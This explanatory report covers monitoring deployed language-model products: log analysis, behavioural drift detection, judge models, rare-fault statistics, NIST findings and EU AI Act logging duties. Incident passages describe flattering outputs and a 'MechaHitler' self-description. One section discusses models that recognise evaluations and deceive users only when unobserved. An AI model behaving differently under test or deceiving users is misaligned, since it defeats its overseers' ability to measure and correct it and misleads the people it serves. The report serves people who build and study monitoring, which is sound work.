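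A week later, xAI was adjusting the prompt again. Grok 4 had been searching the web for Musk's views when users asked for its opinion. It had also found a viral joke about the earlier incident when asked for its surname, and called itself "MechaHitler". Willison (2025) quotes xAI as saying it was "actively monitoring" the results.

The May fault should have been the easiest to detect automatically. Suppose that one in 100,000 answers to unrelated questions normally mentions South African racial politics, and that the altered prompt raised this to one in 100. A sample of 1,000 answers would then contain about ten such mentions, compared with an expected 0.01 at baseline. A toxicity classifier could have detected the July fault in a similar way. The February change was harder to detect because an answer that omits a name looks normal by itself. Comparing answers to matched questions about Musk,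 Trump and other public figures under the old and new prompts would have had a better chance of exposing it. These are inferences, and xAI itself could have caught the May change sooner with an alert for every prompt edit.

### Further cases in 2026

Similar faults have continued, though companies have published less about them. *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, from the small news site aiscroll, reports that on 15 May 2026 the head of OpenAI's programming assistant Codex acknowledged two bugs that had made GPT-5.5 perform worse over the previous 48 hours. The next day he said they were fixed. He acknowledged the bugs in a single social media post, so outsiders don't know how OpenAI found them.

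In August, some ChatGPT subscribers who had chosen GPT-5.6 received answers from the smaller GPT-5.5-mini. In *August 26 Update*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a user reports that OpenAI acknowledged a routing fault affecting about 3% of turns in the Pro and Thinking modes. In the thread *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, one user identified the switch from a field in the server's response that named the model that had answered. Another said the interface still displayed GPT-5.6 Sol.

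It is unclear exactly when the fault was fixed. The forum post mentions a fix on 25 August, but a user in *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch* still saw the fault at about 13:00 Shanghai time on 26 August and found normal routing at about 17:30. The cause is not entirely clear either. A closing reply in the *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* thread, apparently from OpenAI staff, said the company may also deliberately limit access to some models because of an account's activity. A subscriber could not tell a mistake from a deliberate restriction using the model's answers alone.

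On 27 October 2026, OpenAI opened an incident on its status page titled *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026). The incident affected three parts of the API, and the first notice gave no cause. Such an entry at least gives customers a date to check against their own records.

### What user reports contribute

Users helped expose nearly all these faults, and in several cases they noticed them before the company did. They have an advantage over any fixed test because they use the complete product for real work and nobody has to decide in advance what they should look for. Anthropic says it was able to find and fix the Claude Code problems because people sent feedback or posted reproducible examples.

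Different kinds of user feedback can conflict. In GPT-4o's A/B test, users rated individual answers favourably, but within days of the release the public was complaining about flattery. A single flattering answer is pleasant, and the fault becomes obvious only when the model gives the same praise to a terrible idea. An operator that relies on average ratings can therefore miss a fault that many users would recognise if asked about it.

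Complaints are also a noisy measure. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Willison observed in August 2025 that they often turn out to be unfounded, and called that month's fault notable because it was real. An operator can apply a control chart to complaint counts. If a product normally receives 40 independent complaints a day, chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 6.3, and a Shewhart chart would raise an alarm at 59 or more. A fault that added five complaints a day would shift the average by 0.8 standard deviations, and a CUSUM with the settings discussed earlier would take between 10 and 38 days to detect it. A viral post could set off the CUSUM much sooner with no fault at all. Recording the software version, settings and server with each complaint would help more than a control chart, because a fault limited to one version, configuration or server would then stand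 out.

User reports are least reliable when nobody reads the model's answers. InfoQ quotes a commenter who pointed out that a person in a conversation notices poor work and can correct it, while an automated process may run several more tasks before anything visibly fails. Operators of automated processes need their own baselines because they cannot wait for complaints.

The published cases probably exaggerate how often users are the first to notice a fault, because companies have little reason to write about faults that their monitoring catches in testing. If a provider stopped 95 of 100 faults before release and published an account of the five that reached the public, users might have noticed first in every published case. Faults that neither the company nor its users noticed are also missing, and these are likely to be small, gradual or confined to a few people. The incidents therefore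 can't be used to calculate monitoring's success rate, though they can show how it fails.

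## What are the limits, and what does conventional log analysis do better?

For many faults, log analysis is faster and more certain than behavioural monitoring. Log analysis is the study of recorded events such as requests, errors, delays, identities and tool calls. Even a simple form of it, an alert for every edit to Grok's system prompt, could have exposed the May 2025 change almost at once, without a baseline or any statistics.

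### What logs contain and how engineers search them

A program can write a log entry each time it handles a request. For a product built on a language model, a useful entry contains the time, the account that made the request, the versions of the model and harness, whether the call succeeded, how long it took and what it cost. It also contains the tools the model called and the values it passed to them as arguments, such as the recipient and text of an email.

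Conventional log analysis uses rules to pick out individual entries, such as every email to an address outside the company, and thresholds on counts or averages, such as an alert when more than 2% of requests fail within five minutes. Thresholds are statistical, like behavioural monitoring, so they can cause false alarms. To find out what happened in one case, engineers follow its trace, the linked record of every step (called a span) from the customer's message to the answer.

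A log entry shows that a program made a given call at a given time, but a missing entry is much weaker evidence that it didn't. Many tracing systems keep only a sample of traces to save storage. If a system keeps 10% at random, there is a 90% chance that it won't keep the record of an agent's single unauthorised payment. The operator should keep every entry for tools that spend money, send messages or delete data, and store a copy where the agent can't change it.

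Logs also cover only the systems that write to them. Rao and colleagues point out that employees who have an approved AI tool at work may still ask some questions through personal accounts. Those requests never reach the employer's logs.

### The OpenTelemetry conventions

If one team's software records the model's name under "model" and another's under "llm_name", a search using one field name misses the other team's records. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for such records, is developing conventions for generative AI to prevent this. In *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, each call to a model is a span, whose name combines the type of operation with the requested model. Running a tool has its own kind of span, and agents have separate conventions.

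The table lists some of the fields. The names for tokens and duration come from a guide by OpenObserve, a company that makes monitoring software.

| Field | Content | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.request.model` | The model the operator asked for | A wrong setting in the harness |
| `gen_ai.response.model` | The model named in the response | A switch to another model |
| `server.address` | The server's address | Requests going to the wrong host |
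| `error.type` | The kind of failure | A new or more frequent error |
| `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` | The number of tokens in the prompt | Text that someone has added to the prompt |
| `gen_ai.client.operation.duration` | The time the call took | A slowdown |

Comparing the first two fields can expose a routing fault like the one that affected ChatGPT subscribers in August 2026. But the second field records whatever name the provider sends, so a dishonest reseller can fill in the advertised one. Another field, for the provider's name, identifies the format of the record, so records from a service that imitates OpenAI's interface may carry OpenAI's name. OpenTelemetry suggests using the two model names and the server address to identify the system actually in use.

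The software records prompts and answers only if the operator opts in. An older version, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, says that users may type sensitive or identifying information, and requires software that captures text to offer a way to turn capture off. An operator who leaves the option off can count calls, errors and tokens, but can't use those logs to measure tone or refusals expressed in the model's text.

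The conventions are not yet final. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that they moved to their own repository in June 2026, still had "Development" status, and had no official release as of 21 August. OpenObserve nonetheless considers the main fields for chat mature enough for production dashboards, while those for agents are still changing. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* tells makers of existing logging software not to switch to newer versions of the conventions by default. Two programs in one company may therefore use different field names for some time, and a search written for one version could miss entries from the other without warning.

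### One fault seen through both methods

Suppose an energy supplier's assistant looks up prices with a search tool. At 14:00 on 3 June, an engineer installs a new version of the harness with a mistake that makes the tool search last year's price list whenever the model doesn't specify a year. The assistant then quotes old prices in polite, well-formed answers.

No log alert goes off, because every call succeeds and takes the usual time. Answer length, tone and refusals stay the same. But every morning the supplier sends 50 price questions with known answers through its harness, and the assistant normally gets 48 right. On 4 June it gets 20 right, all of them on prices that haven't changed since last year. The drop is too large to be chance, but the supplier can't tell from it whether the fault is in the model, the price list or the harness.

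The probe set detected the fault but could not have identified the affected conversations and accounts. Engineers can find these in the logs. They first compare the trace of one failed question with the trace of the same question from the previous morning. The model's name and the question are the same, but the harness version is new and the tool's "year" argument has changed from 2026 to 2025. They then use a rule to find every call with the 2025 value since 14:00 on 3 June. It returns 1,840 conversations and the associated accounts, so the supplier can send those customers the correct prices.

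If the provider had instead updated the model, and the new version misread price tables, both traces would contain the same tool calls, arguments and documents. The engineers could rule out the harness but would not find the cause in the traces. They would need to test the endpoint itself, for example with logprobs or border inputs.

In the logs, a vague reply to a complaint looks like any other successful request. If the model refuses to criticise one government more often than another, the logs contain the individual refusals, but no single entry shows the bias.

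### How the methods compare

| | Log analysis | Behavioural monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | An entry shows that a particular call happened | An alarm is a statistical claim about many answers |
| Cause | Often visible in a version, argument or error | Usually needs further tests |
| Speed | One event can trigger an alert | An alarm needs enough answers |
| Rare events | A rule can find one case in millions, if someone has described it | A sample often contains no cases |
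| Wrong, evasive or biased answers | Missed if the call succeeds | Detectable if the operator measures the right quality |
| Cost | Little computing per entry, plus storage | Often a judge model's fee for each answer |
| Privacy | Entries link actions to accounts | Scoring requires the text, but totals are enough afterwards |
| Use as evidence | What happened in one case | How the system treats many cases |

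A log rule can detect a problem several days sooner than a statistical comparison of behaviour. Detecting a rise in refusals from 2% to 3% takes about 3,800 answers from after the change, or nearly four days for a product that gives 1,000 answers a day. A rule for payments above €500 flags the first one. However, someone has to think of the rule first, whereas a comparison of embeddings can detect a change that nobody described in advance.

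The log entry with the time, amount and account is the useful evidence in a dispute about a single payment. An alarm about thousands of answers can't establish what happened to one customer. In a discrimination claim, however, a difference between two large groups of matched requests can be strong evidence, while one rejected request proves little.

Removing names from logs doesn't fully protect privacy. Rao and colleagues cite research on AI agents showing that timestamps and details of an agent's activities could help an outsider identify its user, even if the agent's identifier reveals nothing. Totals are safer but less detailed. If only three customers ask about a rare illness, a separate refusal rate for that illness exposes something about them, but counting them in a larger group may hide a fault that affects only them.

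### Reading individual transcripts

A judge model can also read transcripts one at a time and look for a specific fault, such as an agent that claims to have run a test when its record contains no such call. This method finds individual cases that a person can check, as a log search does, but it depends on a judgement about meaning, as a tone score does. The Claude Code investigation of 2026 showed its value on a small scale, when a team member read only five transcripts and found invented facts on turns without reasoning.

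People can't read every transcript from a large product. Rao and colleagues cite the concern that human reviewers may not keep up with the speed and complexity of live systems, and participants in their workshops asked how to combine human labelling with judge models. A common-sense division is to have the judge model screen the transcripts and people check the ones it flags.

For rare faults, even an accurate judge flags mostly harmless answers. If a share $p$ of answers has the fault, the judge finds a share $s$ of these, and it wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, then the share of flagged answers that really have the fault is

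$$\frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}$$

Suppose a fault affects one answer in 100,000, and a judge flags 90% of faulty answers and 0.1% of the others. In a million answers, the judge would flag nine of the ten faulty ones and about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct.

A second judge can reduce the number of flagged cases. If it also recognises 90% of the real cases and confirms 1% of the harmless ones, about eight real cases and ten harmless ones remain, few enough for a person to read. This assumes that the judges' mistakes are independent. Language models share many errors, so the second judge would probably confirm more than 1% of the harmless cases.

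Logs can reduce the number of conversations the judge has to read. If the fault can occur only when an agent issues a refund, and 2,000 of the million conversations include a refund, the judge has to read only those 2,000. At the same error rate, it would wrongly flag about two of them. This works only when the fault is associated with an event that the logs record.

A judge model can also read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers or acts. Rao and colleagues cite Baker and colleagues, who found promising early signs for this approach but called for more research on how to build such monitors. Baker and colleagues also expect a "monitorability tax", meaning that developers may have to accept slightly weaker or more expensive models to keep their agents' behaviour monitorable.

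Even a full transcript leaves some questions open. Anthropic's tool Clio, which finds patterns in how people use Claude, can't definitively determine what a user intended with a request, according to work that Rao and colleagues cite. A nurse and someone planning to harm a relative may ask about a drug's side effects in identical words.

### How many answers a rare fault requires

If a fault occurs independently in a share $p$ of answers, the probability that a sample of $n$ answers contains at least one case is

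$$1 - (1-p)^n \approx 1 - e^{-np}$$

If one answer in 100,000 is a case, the expected number of cases in a sample of 10,000, $np$, is 0.1, and the chance that the sample contains at least one is about 9.5%.

An operator who finds no cases can still calculate how common the fault might be. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which an empty sample would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

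Finding no cases in 10,000 answers therefore means the rate is at most about three in 10,000. A product that gives a million answers a day could still produce 300 cases a day.

| Answers checked | Chance of at least one case, at a rate of 1 in 100,000 | 95% upper bound if there are none |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 1 in 330 |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 1 in 3,300 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 1 in 33,000 |
| 300,000 | 95% | 1 in 100,000 |
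| 1,000,000 | 99.995% | 1 in 330,000 |

Detecting a change in how often a rare fault occurs takes even more data than finding a first case. By the sample-size formula used earlier for refusal rates, an operator needs about 2.4 million answers from each period to show that a fault has doubled from one to two cases per 100,000, compared with about 300,000 answers to detect that the fault exists.

These figures hold only if the operator recognises every case. If the judge finds only 80% of them, the upper bound rises to $3/(0.8n)$, or about one in 2,700 for 10,000 answers. The answers must also be a random sample of the traffic. Sending 1,000 prompts 300 times each produces 300,000 answers but covers only 1,000 different situations. If none of those prompts can trigger the fault, repeating them won't reveal it.

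A rule can often find a rare event in the logs without sampling. For example, an operator worried that an agent will delete a customer's database can search every tool call for commands that do this. But the agent may achieve the same result with a command that the rule doesn't cover, or with a script whose contents the log doesn't record. A simple rule can't detect dangerous medical advice, so a person or a judge model has to read the answers.

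### Faults inside a baseline or an average

If monitoring starts after a fault has begun, a fixed baseline includes the fault as normal behaviour, and the chart may raise its first alarm when somebody repairs the fault. Rolling baselines also absorb faults, but gradually.

A fault that affects only part of the reference period also makes the chart less sensitive. The earlier Shewhart chart for a refusal rate had a mean of 4%, a standard deviation of 0.4 points and an upper limit of 5.2%. If a fault raises the rate to 6% in the last week of the four-week baseline, the mean rises to 4.5% and the standard deviation to $\sqrt{0.4^2 + 0.75 \times 0.25 \times 2^2} \approx 0.95$ points. The upper limit is then about 7.4%, so a later day with 7% refusals would not trigger an alarm.

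An operator who plots the reference period day by day before adopting it would see the jump in the last week. If the fault covers the whole period, the plot looks steady, and the operator needs to compare the product with an older version, a reference model or a written requirement. A reference model won't reveal a bias that it shares with the product. A log of every installation can also help, because it shows what changed shortly before monitoring began.

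Averages also hide faults tied to unusual inputs. Suppose 2% of a coding assistant's answers normally contain a security flaw. After an update, the assistant introduces a flaw every time a request mentions a particular payment system, which happens in one request out of 20,000. The overall rate rises only from 2% to 2.005%. By the same formula, the operator would need about 128 million answers from each period to detect the rise.

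Within the affected group, five requests would be enough to detect the problem. If the normal rate of 2% still applied, the chance of all five answers containing a flaw would be about three in a billion. But the operator has to know which group to look at, and a product's traffic can be divided in a great many ways. An operator that tests thousands of small groups also has to correct for the resulting false alarms.

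Outsiders may not find such a fault even if they look for it. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which several teams had to find a hidden objective in a model. Success depended heavily on access to training data samples, and the team without it failed. An operator that rents its model normally has no access to the training data.

A monitor covers only what its designers chose to measure. Participants in workshops run by Rao and colleagues raised the "streetlight effect", the habit of searching where data are easy to get. Answer length and token counts are easy to record, but it may take months to find out whether advice was good for the customer. Steady metrics can therefore give a false sense of safety.

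### When a model recognises a test

Monitoring with probe sets relies on a model answering a test as it would answer a user. Rao and colleagues report that some models have detected when they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in real use. This is stronger evidence that models recognise tests than that they change their behaviour in response. Rao and colleagues also cite Balesni and colleagues, who describe the most worrying possibility, a model that cooperates while someone is watching and pursues other goals when the risk of detection is low. Detecting such deception is the only barrier that Rao and colleagues list specifically under security monitoring.

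Tests can give a false record of drift even if the model recognises only some of them. Suppose a model misleads users in 5% of real conversations but never does so when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the tests, the measured rate is 2.5%. If the next version recognises 90% of them, the measured rate falls to 0.5%. The operator would see an 80% drop, although the model still misleads users in 5% of real conversations.

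Tests built from production traffic, such as OpenAI's 2026 replay of ChatGPT conversations (discussed earlier), are harder to recognise because real users wrote the prompts. A judge model could also barely distinguish OpenAI's most realistic simulations of coding tasks from real runs.

The judge's failure to tell the two runs apart is encouraging, but the model under test might still detect something the judge missed, such as a date that doesn't fit the rest of the conversation. OpenAI's comparison of replayed and live rates is a better check, but a gap could arise because the model detected the simulation or because the simulation was inaccurate, so the operator would still have to examine individual cases.

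Measuring production traffic directly avoids most of the problem because operators examine the answers that users receive. It can't cover situations that haven't occurred yet, so operators still need tests. Those tests become less useful if a provider can recognise them and treat them differently from other requests.

### What practitioners told NIST

Many of these limits appear in *NIST AI 800-4*, a report by Rao and colleagues that the US standards agency published in March 2026. Its literature review began with 23 papers and grew to 87 as the researchers followed citations and suggestions. The report also drew on three workshops in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by theme, and the team sorted passages from the papers the same way.

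The report lists problems, but the number of remarks on a subject doesn't measure how common or serious the problem is. The quotations are anonymous and come from notes, so readers can't tell whether a remark reflects one company's trouble or a whole industry's. The workshops took place more than a year and a half ago, and monitoring tools have changed since. The report is still useful as evidence of what people who run these systems found difficult.

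Participants asked how to set a baseline for drift, how far a measure may deviate before someone has to act, and how to tell whether a model has become stale. They also lacked good sets of correct answers to test against. One paper in the review notes that correct labels for live data are often late, expensive or unavailable, which explains the appeal of measures that need no labels, such as length. One participant asked what happens to drift monitoring when operators respond quickly to each alarm. Frequent corrections change the system, so the record contains their effects as well as the original drift.

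The report identifies scattered logs as the main barrier to operational monitoring. One request may pass through a company's own server, a search service, a provider's API and several tools, each with its own log. If one service doesn't pass on the shared request number, the trace breaks there. Multi-agent systems are even harder to monitor, because messages take time to arrive and no one can record every agent's state at the same instant.

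Participants also described a lack of standards for monitoring. One said it was "unclear what exactly to monitor and how", and others didn't know what to do after finding an anomaly. Public databases of AI incidents use different criteria, so their counts aren't comparable. The OpenTelemetry conventions standardise field names, but they don't specify which refusal rate is acceptable or how large a shift should trigger an investigation.

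Participants wanted to know how to check a system's logs without compromising its users' privacy. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and contracts with business customers may also block sharing. A customer and a provider may each have part of the evidence about a fault and be unable to combine it. The open questions in NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the findings, include how often to monitor and how to combine automated and human checks.

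### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires logging and monitoring only for systems it classifies as high-risk. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, these include systems for employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, and certain AI in products that other EU laws regulate. A shopping assistant would normally fall outside these groups.

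In the Act, a "provider" is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, even if it rents the underlying model from someone else. In the table, this company is the "supplier", to avoid confusion with companies that host models, and an organisation that uses the system is the "user organisation".

| Article | Duty | Who has it | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
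| 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime | Supplier | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 19 | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Supplier | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 26 | Monitor the system in use, report risks and serious incidents, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months | User organisation | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
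| 72 | Run a documented system of post-market monitoring | Supplier | 2 August 2026, with doubts about its present effect |

The two later dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", which entered into force on 27 July 2026. The 2027 date applies to the uses that the Act lists, such as employment, and the 2028 date applies to AI in regulated products. As of December 2026, the three articles on logs and their use are therefore not yet binding.

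Article 72 is in a different chapter, which the Omnibus did not postpone. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a database of regulations, therefore treats the duty as applicable since 2 August 2026 to suppliers of AI in certain regulated products. But the rules for classifying a system as high-risk don't apply until the later dates, and the Omnibus generally exempts systems already on the market by then, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. So the duty probably has little practical effect today.

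Article 12 does not specify most of what logs must contain. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page, they must cover events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and that support later monitoring. The Act sets a minimum list only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The appliedAI Institute notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record for other systems. The institute treats drift detection as one way to do post-market monitoring.

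Article 72 requires more than keeping logs. The amended text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* page requires suppliers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, and to evaluate whether it still complies with the Act. The Omnibus lists bias, unpredictable behaviour and poor accuracy among the risks these requirements address. A record of calls and errors can't reveal most of these risks, so compliance will probably require some behavioural measurement, although the Act names no method. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template for the monitoring plan.

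Article 26 of the AI Act also requires the user organisation to inform the supplier or distributor and the authorities, and to suspend use, if it finds reason to think that normal use may present a risk as the Act defines it (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 26*). The Act doesn't specify how much statistical evidence counts as a reason. A single log entry that shows a dangerous action would be easier to assess than a refusal rate just above its control limit.

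Six months of logs may be too little to detect slow drift. If a refusal rate rises by 0.02 points a day, it rises by about 3.7 points in six months, and an operator that has deleted all older logs can't show when the rise began. Six months is a minimum, but data protection law may limit how long the operator can keep records that identify people. An operator can reduce this conflict by keeping the original baseline as totals, without names or text, and deleting the log entries used to calculate it.

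Bias monitoring creates another conflict with privacy, because comparing how a system treats ethnic or religious groups may require data on who belongs to them. The Omnibus permits suppliers and user organisations to process such sensitive data to detect and correct certain harmful biases, where this is strictly necessary and under strict safeguards. This permission now also covers AI systems that are not high-risk. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the new provision doesn't require anyone to look for bias in those systems, so the operators of most chatbots can decide whether to do so.
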